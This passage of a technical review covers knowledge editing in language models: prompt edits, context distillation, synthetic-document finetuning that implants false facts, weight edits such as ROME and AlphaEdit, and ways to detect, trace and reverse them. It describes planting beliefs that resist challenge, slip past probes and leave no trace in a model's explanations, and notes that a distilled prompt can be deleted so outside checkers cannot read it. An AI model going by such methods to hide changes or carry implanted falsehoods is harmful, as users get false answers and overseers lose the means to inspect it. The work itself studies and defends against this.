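On Gemma 3 1B, ten examples were enough to replace the instruction to add or multiply three single-digit numbers, with 100% accuracy. For naming a country's capital, accuracy was 79.0% with the instruction in the prompt and 47.6% with the patch. The test closest to fact editing used made-up dictionaries, in which each key has an arbitrary value. The table gives the percentage of values the model returned correctly.

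| Entries in the dictionary | Dictionary in the prompt | Patch, question worded as in the examples | Patch, question worded differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 16 | 100 | 98 | 53.0 |
| 32 | 100 | 91 | 42.7 |

So the patch passes a reliability test but increasingly fails a generalization test as the dictionary grows. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting to the wording of the examples. Their scores measure how well a patch replaces the prompt, but not how it affects answers on other subjects.

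### Training the model to match its prompted self

Another way to make a prompt's effect permanent is *context distillation*. A "teacher" model sees the prompt, and a "student" model learns to reproduce the teacher's output without seeing it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) traces the technique to 2021.

*In-Context Editing* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to single facts. Its method, *consistent in-context editing* (ICE), changes the weights, so it is a parametric edit by the definitions used here. Other papers use "ICE" for editing through the prompt alone, so a reader who finds the term in a table of results should check which method it refers to.

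To reduce the overfitting that comes with finetuning on a single example, Qi and colleagues add a second goal, which is that the model should give the same probabilities with and without the sentence about Merz:

loss = −log p(Friedrich Merz | question) + λ · KL( p(· | sentence, question) ‖ p(· | question) )

The KL term is zero when the two distributions are identical. At each training step, the software holds the distribution with the sentence in the prompt fixed and moves the other one toward it, then recomputes both with the new weights. The first term is necessary because a model may still answer "Scholz" even with the sentence in its prompt, as the cases of stubborn knowledge showed, and matching the prompted model would then preserve the mistake. GPT-4 writes the sentences, and the training changes five layers.

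On recent facts from Wikidata, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the new answer every time after this training. It scored 61.0% on portability, which here includes rewordings, and 46.4% on locality, while ROME scored 36.6% and 30.4%. But ordinary finetuning of the same five layers reached 59.3% and 41.5%, so most of the lead over ROME doesn't come from the context. The gain over finetuning was clearer in the text after the answer, where a measure of how improbable the text is under the original model fell from 71 to 34 (lower is better).

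### Learning from the student's own answers

In the older form of context distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher has written. After a mistake of its own, it is then in a situation that the training never covered. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the text instead:

1. The student answers a question without the prompt.
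2. The teacher reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and computes its own probabilities for every token in that answer.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

They used this to distill system prompts, including one for medical multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 68.4% correctly without the prompt and 72.2% with it. After distillation, it answered 76.7% correctly without the prompt, compared with 75.2% for the older method. The distilled model outscored the prompted one, so it must have gained something besides the prompt, probably from the additional practice questions it saw in training. Ye and colleagues explain a similar result with math problems and games the same way.

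The teacher also has to stay fixed. A smaller model scored 56.8% on the medical questions when it learned from a frozen teacher, but 50.0% when it served as its own teacher and changed during training.

These prompts describe how to handle a type of question. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the technique to facts with a method called CODE. The teacher model's prompt contains a story that explains why the fact changed. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the story could be that workers dismantled and moved it under a diplomatic agreement. The student model is not given the story. It first trains on the teacher's best explanations, then generates its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities.

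CODE is meant to prevent *self-refutation*, in which an edited model gives the new answer and then retracts it. To provoke this, Li and colleagues offered the model both answers and asked it to say more about the subject. On direct and provocative questions combined, AlphaEdit's rate of self-refutation was close to 30%. CODE's rate was between 4.4% and 11.9% in the main tests, as judged by another language model.

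Li and colleagues also forced an unedited Qwen2.5-7B to begin its reply with the new answer. It contradicted itself in 95.6% of cases, but in only 6.6% when the prompt included the story. They conclude that inserting an isolated fact is flawed in principle, whatever the algorithm. A simpler explanation is that the unedited model had no reason to accept the new answer and was correcting an apparent error. The drop to 6.6% is more informative because it suggests that a reason for the change helps the model keep to the new answer. In the chancellor example, the operator could use the true story of the 2025 election as that reason.

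### If the prompt comes back

An operator who distills the sentence about Merz but leaves it in the system prompt as a precaution may make the model less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and then put the original prompt back. Accuracy fell in 8 of the 14, and the prompt often overturned answers that the distilled model got right without it. The training had adjusted only what the model does without the prompt, so nothing kept its behavior with the prompt stable.

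Their remedy adds a term that pulls the student's output with the prompt toward its output without the prompt. This reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. The tasks were medical questions, harmful-content classification, games and mathematics, so we don't know how often distilling a single fact would cause the same problem. But an operator should test the edited model both with and without the sentence.

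### What happens to the sentence

A prompt, a set of per-token changes and a distilled model can all produce "Friedrich Merz" with nearly the same probabilities, so a reader can't tell from a correct answer which one was used. In practice, they differ in how long they last and whom they affect. A per-token change applies to one token, a prompt applies to the conversations that include it, and a distilled change, like any weight edit, affects everyone who uses the model.

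The other difference is whether anyone can still read what the operator changed. Distillation needs the original sentence or system prompt only during training. Afterwards the operator can delete the text, and the model will behave much as if it were still there. Wang and colleagues list the risk of exposing sensitive instructions to users among the drawbacks of keeping a prompt in place. An operator with that concern benefits from deleting the text, but unless the operator keeps a copy, an outside checker loses the only part of the edit they could have read.

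## How well each kind of edit lasts and spreads

An edited model may answer "Friedrich Merz" when asked who Germany's chancellor is, but still put Olaf Scholz on the guest list when a user asks it to plan a European summit. It may also abandon that answer as soon as the user objects. Slocum and colleagues tested three kinds of edit for both problems: a system prompt, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning. They measured *belief depth*, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. The measure covers behavior and internal states, so it doesn't depend on whether a language model can believe anything in the human sense.

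They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What the edit has to override |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News coverage |
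| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The edit about Merz is closest to the first grade, because training text that ends in January 2025 doesn't rule out a later change of government.

The system prompts were a strong baseline because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive ones for each fact, and the reported scores come from the one that worked best. AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it accepts only single sentences. A short sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" lost its connection to the rest of the story, while a longer one made the key vector less distinct. Adding more rewordings of each sentence didn't consistently help. The comparison therefore shows how well AlphaEdit works on a detailed story, which its developers didn't design it for.

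### Tasks that never mention the fact

One of the false facts is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far it had spread, Slocum and colleagues used three tests:

- *Downstream tasks* need the fact for some practical purpose, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- *Causal implications* are questions about direct consequences, such as the safety rules for heat in commercial bakeries.
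- *Fermi estimates* are rough calculations that would come out differently if the fact were true. A bakery's maintenance budget, for example, depends on how quickly its ovens wear out.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the scores leave out unclear responses.

Models edited by prompt or by synthetic documents mostly used the false facts in all three tests, except for the egregiously false ones. AlphaEdit did poorly in all three. Some edits affected distantly related topics. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. This spread is more surprising for document training than for prompting, since the training documents look nothing like tasks such as writing oven software.

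This fits the advantage of varied documents described earlier. When the number of documents was fixed, using more kinds hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on the indirect tests. An operator who checks an edit only with direct questions would miss this difference.

The results for the first grade are less informative because the unedited model already treated many of the false versions as plausible. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was often that the event hadn't happened.

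### Challenges and longer reasoning

To test how well the false facts held up, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. The researchers also asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

Prompted models often stopped asserting the false fact under this pressure. We would expect this if the older knowledge is still in the weights, since the challenge amounts to an instruction to ignore the prompt. AlphaEdit's edits also held up poorly. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept asserting the false fact, and their answers sometimes supported it with details from the documents.

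Egregiously false facts were the exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. One question is therefore not enough to tell whether training has implanted such a fact.

To test whether the document-trained models were only pretending to believe the false fact, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that it was true. The unedited model scored well on direct questions, but its score fell when they told it to scrutinize its answer, while the document-trained models' scores hardly changed.

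Longer reasoning didn't undo the training either. In Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering, it had no consistent effect on six implanted facts. In one case the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that, so it doesn't cover models that can reason productively for much longer.

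An operator can partly predict which edits will succeed. The probability the unedited model assigns to the false answer explained roughly 60% of the variation in most of the test scores. Plausible facts needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious ones benefited from more. Generating the full set of 40,000 documents cost about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5. Also stating the fact in the system prompt didn't reliably help, and it made the results significantly worse for egregious facts.

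### When the conversation brings back the old answer

A weight edit can also fail when nobody is challenging it. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon. The edited model may go back to answering "Apple" if the conversation has just mentioned the iPhone.

They built a dataset called CHED to measure this. It takes facts from CounterFact and puts a sentence in front of each, containing the subject, the old answer, the new answer or something that the Wikidata database links to one of them. An edit counts as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new answer and never mention the old one. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits with MEMIT:

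| Sentence before the question | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9 |
| Names the subject | 86.4 |
| Names the old answer | 46.4 |
| Names something linked to the old answer | 72.7 |
| Names the new answer | 93.6 |

In our example, a user who asks who the current chancellor is after discussing Scholz's government would be more likely to get the answer "Scholz" than a user who asks at the start of the conversation.

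Park and colleagues chose the linked words to be distracting, so an average conversation should disrupt fewer edits. In a shorter test of only the next 10 tokens, 86.5% of edits survived a sentence linked to the old answer, and 92.4% survived an unrelated one. When the same sentences came in a user message, the figures fell to 73.9% and 87.4%. Park and colleagues suspect that chat training makes models attend more closely to what users write.

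The CoRE method includes distracting words when it computes the target vector, and penalizes differences between the resulting hidden states. When a sentence naming the old answer came first, this raised the success rate from 46.4% to 55.4%, so about 45% of edits still failed.

There is no comparable table for prompt edits. Park and colleagues also tried IKE, which puts worked examples in the prompt, but left it out of their main results because it succeeded in only 0–1% of cases under this strict measure. This is a reason not to assume that in-context edits work well at scale just because they are in the model's prompt.

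### What probes find inside the model

Slocum and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input, to separate true from false answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They then applied it to the implanted facts. An edit passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false.

On this standard test, both prompts and synthetic documents succeeded for most facts not graded egregious. A system prompt can therefore change the internal states associated with truth without changing the weights. But prompted models stopped asserting the same facts when challenged, so passing this test doesn't show that an edit will last.

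In the second, adversarial test, Slocum and colleagues looked for *any* direction in the hidden states that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements, rather than using a probe trained on general knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included another 20 true facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic.

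This probe identified most of the implanted false facts, whichever method had put them there. The exceptions were among the most plausible facts implanted with synthetic documents, where it missed all of those from after the model's training cutoff and three of the five from before it. Without the implanted true facts in its training data, the probe caught more of the pre-cutoff facts but still none of the post-cutoff ones. A more complex classifier might do better, since this one could use only a single direction at a single layer.

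Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may believe an implanted false fact even when a probe can distinguish it from true ones, because the probe may be reacting to some quirk of the training text. One probe they examined relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. Synthetic documents also contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The researchers implanted true facts to control for such quirks, but this can't rule out every one.

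### One edit after another

The main tests of belief depth used one fact per model, but an operator will usually add corrections over months. Ren and colleagues applied edits in sequence and scored the model after 1, 10 and 100 edits, and after all the edits in a dataset.

Ren and colleagues used stricter scoring than many earlier papers, which fed the model the correct answer token by token and checked its prediction of each next token. They let the model write its own answer, and another model judged whether it matched the correct one. Those judgments agreed with human raters in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

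With Llama 3.1 8B and a standard question-answering dataset, the methods failed after different numbers of edits. ROME's reliability was 80% after one edit, 73% after ten and 2% after fifty. MEMIT's was 71% after 500 edits and zero by 1,000. AlphaEdit lasted longest among the methods that change the original weights, with 69.49% reliability after all the edits in the dataset. However, its portability, the share of questions about an edit's consequences that it got right, was only 8.58%. SCR, which retrieves stored sentences and checks their relevance, had 84.40% reliability and 46.41% portability.

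The pattern was similar for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers:

| Method | Reliability, one edit | Reliability, sequence | Generalization, sequence | Locality, sequence | Portability, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
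| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

As in *Cortex*, the locality column counts correct answers, so even the unedited model scores only 15.5%. AlphaEdit's score of 8.0% therefore means it lost about half of the unedited model's correct answers, not that it changed 92% of all answers.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether answers to unrelated questions still matched the original model's word for word after a sequence of edits. AlphaEdit left 1.3% of these answers unchanged, SCR 46.0%, and GRACE, the lookup table of corrections, 100%. This check counts harmless rewordings as changes, but it shows that SCR affects many answers it should leave alone, even though it doesn't change the weights.

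He, Song and Sun, who developed the winning method, SCR, also co-wrote this comparison, which presents SCR as a reference baseline and not as a direct competitor. Settings also matter a great deal for AlphaEdit. In one check on Llama 3.1 8B, changing a single setting raised its reliability after sequential edits from 37.20% to 66.72%, but on Llama 2 and Mistral it failed almost completely with either value. The gap in portability is probably too wide for tuning to explain, but a comparison by a group with no method of its own would be more convincing.

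Another experiment suggests that weight edits also make a model worse at using text it is given. Ren and colleagues took a model edited 1,000 times with AlphaEdit and gave it the same retrieved sentences that SCR uses. It reached 29.5% portability, compared with 46.3% for the unedited model given the same sentences.

SCR took about twice as long as AlphaEdit to answer a question, because it searches the store and reads a longer prompt every time. But AlphaEdit first needed about 14 seconds to make each edit.

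### Why small weight changes might do wide damage

Ren and colleagues explain the failures by the geometry of hidden states. Across many texts, hidden states vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. With n texts, the typical size of the variation in direction k is σ_k/√n, where σ_k is a singular value, the same kind of measure that described the layer's keys in the section on weight editing. If an edit moves the hidden state by c_k in that direction, the relative change is

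R_k = |c_k| / (σ_k/√n) = √n · |c_k| / σ_k

Suppose the hidden state typically varies by 2 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an edit moves it by 0.1 in both. Relative to the typical variation, the change is 0.05 in the first direction and 10 in the second, so later layers receive a value in the second direction far outside its usual range. If T such edits all push the same way, the relative change is T times as large.

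The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Hidden states really do have such weak directions, which the paper calls *dimensional collapse*.
2. Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation of its effect.
3. The directions themselves stay the same while the edits accumulate.

Ren and colleagues find that the third assumption breaks down as edits accumulate, especially for the weak directions. They argue that the damage may be worse than the formula predicts, and they describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

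We also can't tell from the formula whether the model uses the weak directions for anything. To connect the theory with behavior, Ren and colleagues correlated the relative change with test scores over a sequence of edits. For reliability, the correlation was −0.96 with MEMIT and −0.86 with ROME. With AlphaEdit it was only −0.20, which was not statistically significant. Since the relative change grows with every edit while the scores fall, we would expect a strong correlation for MEMIT and ROME even if one didn't cause the other.

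Some of the measurements fit the theory poorly. In layer 5 of the DeepSeek model, a single AlphaEdit edit produced a relative change above 1 in 99.98% of directions. Yet after 100 such edits, the model averaged 53.12% on five mathematics tests, barely below its 53.47% before editing. The average relative change in that layer was 337, but almost all of it came from one direction, with a value of 1.38 million. In layers 10 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average size of the change was identical to two decimal places for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which is odd if the figures reflect what each method did.

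The collapse of ROME and MEMIT is well supported, but its cause is still uncertain. The mathematics results also contradict the paper's broader claim that weight editing *consistently* damages a model's core abilities. ROME's average fell to zero after 100 edits, but AlphaEdit's hardly changed.

### Damage to facts nearby

An edited model may lose particular facts even if its general abilities survive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, traced this with a network of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, where two facts are linked if they share an entity. An edit might change the capital of France from Paris to Lyon. They then test the model on facts one to five links away that it answered correctly before the edit.

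The edits came from finetuning LoRA adapters on questions and answers about both the new fact and unrelated subjects. In Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9% of the tested facts one link away from the edited fact became wrong, as did 74.6% of those five links away.

Near and distant facts differed so little that this looks partly like general damage rather than errors that pass from one fact to the next. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 50 unrelated questions to guard against that, but 50 is a small sample. The damage varied widely between models and datasets. After 100 edits from a multi-step question set, 9.3% of the tested facts became wrong in Gemma-4-31B, compared with 89.7% in Qwen3.5-9B.

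A fact is popular if its answer is also the answer to many other questions. In all four models tested, among facts the model already had right, popular ones were more likely than others to become wrong after a nearby edit. Editing a popular fact also tended to damage more of its neighbors, though this was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B.

Zhang and colleagues used this to reduce the damage by penalizing, during training, any change in the model's answers to a small set of popular questions. The average share of facts that became wrong in Qwen3.5-9B fell only from 79.8% to 68.0%. These experiments didn't include AlphaEdit or synthetic documents, so we don't know how much of this damage those methods would cause. Still, an operator who edits a fact about Germany should retest well-known facts about the country as well as obscure ones.

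### Whether an explanation reveals the edit

Someone who can't see the weights or the system prompt can still ask the model why it gave an answer. The evidence so far suggests that the reply doesn't reliably show whether anyone has edited the fact behind the answer.

Ren and colleagues give several examples of output from edited reasoning models. In one, the edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is the son of Oedipus. The model began with "Dagobert?", rejected the name, and then invented a family history that led it to the Frankish king Clovis I. Its final answer was neither the edited fact nor the true one. In another, the edit gave Kanye West a child named William Walker Scranton. The model turned "William Walker" into a character that West had supposedly played in the film *The Pursuit of Happyness*, and answered a question about the film instead.

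In these cases, the edit changed the first words of the reasoning but little of the information the model used afterwards. A reader would see confident historical or biographical detail and no sign of an edit. The document-trained model that settled on 450°F for cakes was more coherent, but its reasoning didn't show that the figure came from training either.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how a model reached its answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) used edits to check seven methods for testing faithfulness. For example, one copy of a model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both should answer "No", but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good method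 should give the faithful explanation the higher score.

None of the seven methods beat random guessing, which is right half the time, on every task with both models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The most dependable method rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It did significantly better than chance in five of eight tests. Two others scored close to zero, largely because they give yes-or-no verdicts and a tie counts as a failure.

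Part of the problem is the edits themselves, most of which Zaman and Srivastava made through the prompt. On a task about capital cities, the edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the other one in more than half of cases, which suggests that many of those edits hadn't worked. But the edits did better on the multi-step questions, and no method was significantly better than chance there either.

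In the main tests, the researchers wrote explanations to fit each edit. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own explanations, they often left out the edited fact in the tasks about capitals and counting objects. With a weight edit, there may be no prompt to check the model's explanation against.

A user can sometimes discover an edit by asking the model about its training. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models could identify the false claim that their recent finetuning had added, and models trained on synthetic documents alone could do so for some facts. The web pages and tags that keep the new fact out of unrelated answers also made it harder for the models to identify, so asking is less likely to reveal the edit.

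## What traces an edit leaves, and whether it can be undone

Asking a model about its training is an unreliable way to discover an edit, so an inspector has to look for other traces. The traces they can find depend on whether they have only the model's outputs, the edited weights, or the weights from before and after the edit.

### Detecting a hidden prompt from the outputs

A service could add the sentence about Merz to every question without telling its users. Youssef and colleagues tested whether a user could detect this from the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, which some services return with the text.

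They took 2,000 CounterFact questions and gave each to the model twice, once with an IKE editing prompt in front and once without. They used half of these 4,000 inputs to train a simple classifier on the ten probabilities and the other half to test it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier caught 86.1% of the edited answers, and 80.2% of the answers it flagged were edited. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 83.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 82.8% for GPT-J and 86.5% for GPT2-XL.

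This is probably because an editing prompt makes the model unusually certain. Youssef and colleagues checked how highly GPT2-XL's final answer ranked among all tokens after each of the model's 48 layers. The rank kept changing until the last layer without an edit, but stopped changing after layer 29 with one. A more certain model puts more probability on one token, and this shows in the ten numbers even if we don't know which tokens they belong to.

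But the test was easier than the real task, because IKE's worked examples made the edited inputs much longer than the bare questions. In one sample, the edited inputs averaged about 877 tokens, compared with 8 for the questions. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize a prompt full of examples rather than a changed fact. A fairer test would include long prompts that don't change any facts, since deployed assistants usually have long system prompts.

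Half of the test inputs contained an edit, which is also unrealistic. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 21% of the unedited answers. If a service edited 10 of every 1,000 answers, the classifier would flag about 9 of those and about 211 of the other 990, so roughly 96% of its flags would be wrong.

All three models have at most 8 billion parameters. The method also works only if the provider returns the probabilities. The paper gives GPT-3.5 as an example of a commercial model with this feature, but someone using an ordinary chat window sees only the text.

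### Getting the old answer back from a prompted model

After an edit, GPT-J's original answer was still among its ten most likely tokens in more than 60% of cases. Youssef and colleagues therefore tried to bring it back with a *reversal token*, an extra input vector between the editing prompt and the question. They trained only this vector and left the weights alone, using the loss

loss = KL(P_both ‖ P_plain) + KL(P_token ‖ P_plain)

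P_plain is the model's predictions given only the question, P_token given the token and the question, and P_both given the editing prompt, the token and the question. The first term trains the vector to cancel the edit, and the second keeps it from changing answers when there is no edit.

With one reversal token, Llama 3.1 8B gave its original next token in 82.4% of cases on average, up from 0.6%. GPT-J reached 79.5%, while GPT2-XL's results varied widely between training runs. The tokens also changed 9% to 16% of answers to unedited questions, depending on the model, so it would be better to use them only where there is reason to suspect an edit.

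A chat user can't do any of this, because training the vector requires access to the weights, and the vector can't be typed into a chat. Youssef and colleagues also searched for ordinary tokens with the same effect. In GPT2-XL, the marker that opens a new text restored up to 76% of the original answers, probably because the model has learned that text before the marker is irrelevant. In Llama 3.1, the best ordinary token they found restored less than 1%.

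An operator who controls the prompt can delete the editing text. Reversal tokens are more useful to someone who runs the model but receives its prompts from software they don't control. The tokens restore the answer the model would give from its weights alone, whether or not it is true, so in our example the user would get the outdated answer "Scholz".

### Naming the new answer from the edited weights

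An edit to a model's weights can't be undone by removing a prompt. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines what an inspector can learn from the edited weights without the original ones. One of its examples is an edit that changes the German chancellor from Scholz to Merz.

Their tool, EditScope, is a retrained copy of the model that names an edit's new answer. Building it takes three steps:

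1. Make several hundred separate edits to the model. Save each edited matrix together with its new answer.
2. Put one of these matrices into the model and give the model five meaningless tokens as input. The input is the same for every matrix.
3. Train the other weights of one layer until the model outputs the answer that belongs to the matrix.

Since the input never changes, the model can get the answer only from the matrix. Youssef and colleagues trained on 600 matrices and tested on others. For ROME edits, EditScope identified the new answer with 99.4% accuracy on GPT2-XL, 96.5% on Llama 3 8B and 91.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. It did only slightly worse on types of facts not in its training set. Youssef and colleagues attribute this accuracy to overfitting, because ROME makes the new answer so likely that the edit leaves a strong mark on the matrix.

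A separate classifier correctly identified the relation from 30 possibilities 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% of the time for Llama 3, compared with about 3% for guessing. In the chancellor example, an inspector could therefore learn the name "Friedrich Merz" and perhaps that the edit concerns a political office, but these tools don't identify Germany as the subject.

Another obstacle is practical: whoever builds EditScope needs the original matrix to make the training edits, although later users don't. An inspector who has the original matrix can compare it directly with the edited one, which reveals more than EditScope does.

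### Removing the strongest parts of a matrix

Youssef and colleagues also tried to undo edits without the original weights. They used *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a singular value σ times the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ, a product of the same form as a ROME update. When a key enters the layer, the piece outputs u multiplied by σ and by the key's component along v. Both vectors have length 1, so σ alone determines how strong the piece is. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

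In the toy layer from the section on weight editing, the original matrix has two singular values of 1. The edit changes them to 1.43 and 0.98. The piece with the larger singular value has a row vector of about (0.74, 0.67), close to the subject's key, (0.6, 0.8), so the edit shows up as an unusually strong piece.

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues removed the strongest pieces. In the toy layer this would remove half of the matrix, but W in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 pieces, so removing 15 leaves more than 99% of them. The table shows the best reversal result for each method and model, alongside EditScope's accuracy.

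| Edit | Model | New answer named by EditScope (%) | Original next token restored (%) | Pieces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 94.5 | 11 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 | 15 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 62.9 | 10 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 54.9 | 33 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 74.8 | 54 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9 | 81 | 475 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 64 | 2,162 |

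The differences between models come partly from how concentrated the edit is. In GPT2-XL, the strongest component of the edited matrix points in almost the same direction as ROME's update, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Llama 3, the similarity is only 0.20, and the edit is spread over several components.

AlphaEdit leaves a much fainter trace because it writes into directions that the saved keys hardly use. EditScope almost never identified the new answer, and reversing the edit in Llama 3 required removing more than half of the pieces. Youssef and colleagues checked that Llama 3 kept its general abilities after they removed 15 pieces to undo a ROME edit, but reported no such check for AlphaEdit.

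Removing the new answer is easier than restoring the old one. One ROME edit changed Llama 3's answer for the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium. After the reversal, the model answered the United States. Reversing the chancellor edit could also produce a third name. The researchers found the best number of pieces by comparing the results with the original model's answers, which an inspector without the original can't do.

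The same operation can also indicate whether somebody has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model wrote for unrelated Wikipedia passages. GPT-J averaged 1.37 continuations with the original matrix and 2.46 after a ROME edit. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, which averaged 1.36 before the edit and 1.84 after.

These reversals are also evidence that the old fact survives a weight edit. ROME adds a matrix to W without first erasing anything, so weakening the addition brings back the old answer. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) also recovered supposedly replaced answers from edited models.

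### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Removing the strongest pieces affects every edit in the matrix, including those the operator wants to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to undo only chosen edits. They assume that each edit occupies a few entries of the vectors u and v in the strongest pieces.

Their method multiplies each of these entries by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It trains the gates to make the model's predictions for the chosen facts match those of a copy without the strongest pieces, and to change the hidden states as little as possible at all tokens except the last one of the subject's name. The method also rescales each vector to its original length, which helps preserve the other edits.

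Jiang and colleagues edited 100 facts and then reversed 50 of the edits together. Mistral-7B, edited with ROME, gave its original next token for 31% of these 50 facts before the reversal and 84% after it. For 90% of the other 50, the reversal left the next token unchanged. On Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the reversal restored the original next token for only 50% to 59% of the chosen facts, and changed the next token for more than 40% of the facts it should have left alone.

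An operator could instead use AlphaEdit to write the old answers back in. For ROME edits from CounterFact, this preserved more of the other edits than the gates did (85% to 94%, versus 74% to 90%). On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the gates preserved more (77% to 93%, versus 47% to 86%).

Both approaches require someone to know first which facts to reverse. Neither used the original model in these tests, so both targeted an approximation of it and could reproduce the approximation's errors.

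### Comparing the weights before and after

An operator who has kept the original matrix can undo an edit exactly by putting that matrix back. Undoing one edit in a series is harder, because each edit builds on the ones before it.

The toy layer shows why. The first edit changed the output for the key (0.6, 0.8), and 96% of that change also reached a second subject, with the key (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the operator then edits the second subject so that it returns exactly the right value. Subtracting the first edit would then move that output by (−0.384, −0.192), making it wrong again. It is safer to go back to the original weights and apply only the edits that should stay.

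Comparing the two versions also shows what the edits were about. Sun and colleagues derive this from MEMIT's formula:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the edited subjects, but the inverse mixes them with C₀. To separate them, we can use the identity

K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (I + K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁) K₁ᵀ

Both sides multiply out to K₁ᵀ + K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁K₁ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverses of the two expressions in parentheses gives a new form for K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. Substituting it into the formula and multiplying by C₀ from the right, we get

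ΔW C₀ = R (I + K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹ K₁ᵀ

Everything to the left of the final K₁ᵀ is a matrix of coefficients, so each row of ΔW C₀ is a weighted sum of the subjects' keys.

An inspector can first find how many facts the operator edited. If the edits are independent, that number is the rank of ΔW, meaning its number of linearly independent rows. Rounding adds many tiny singular values to a real difference matrix, so in practice the inspector would count only the singular values that are much larger than the rest.

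The rows of ΔW C₀ also point to the subjects. A row doesn't spell out "Germany", so the inspector needs a list of candidate names. They run the original model on each name to get its key k, then compute

score = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

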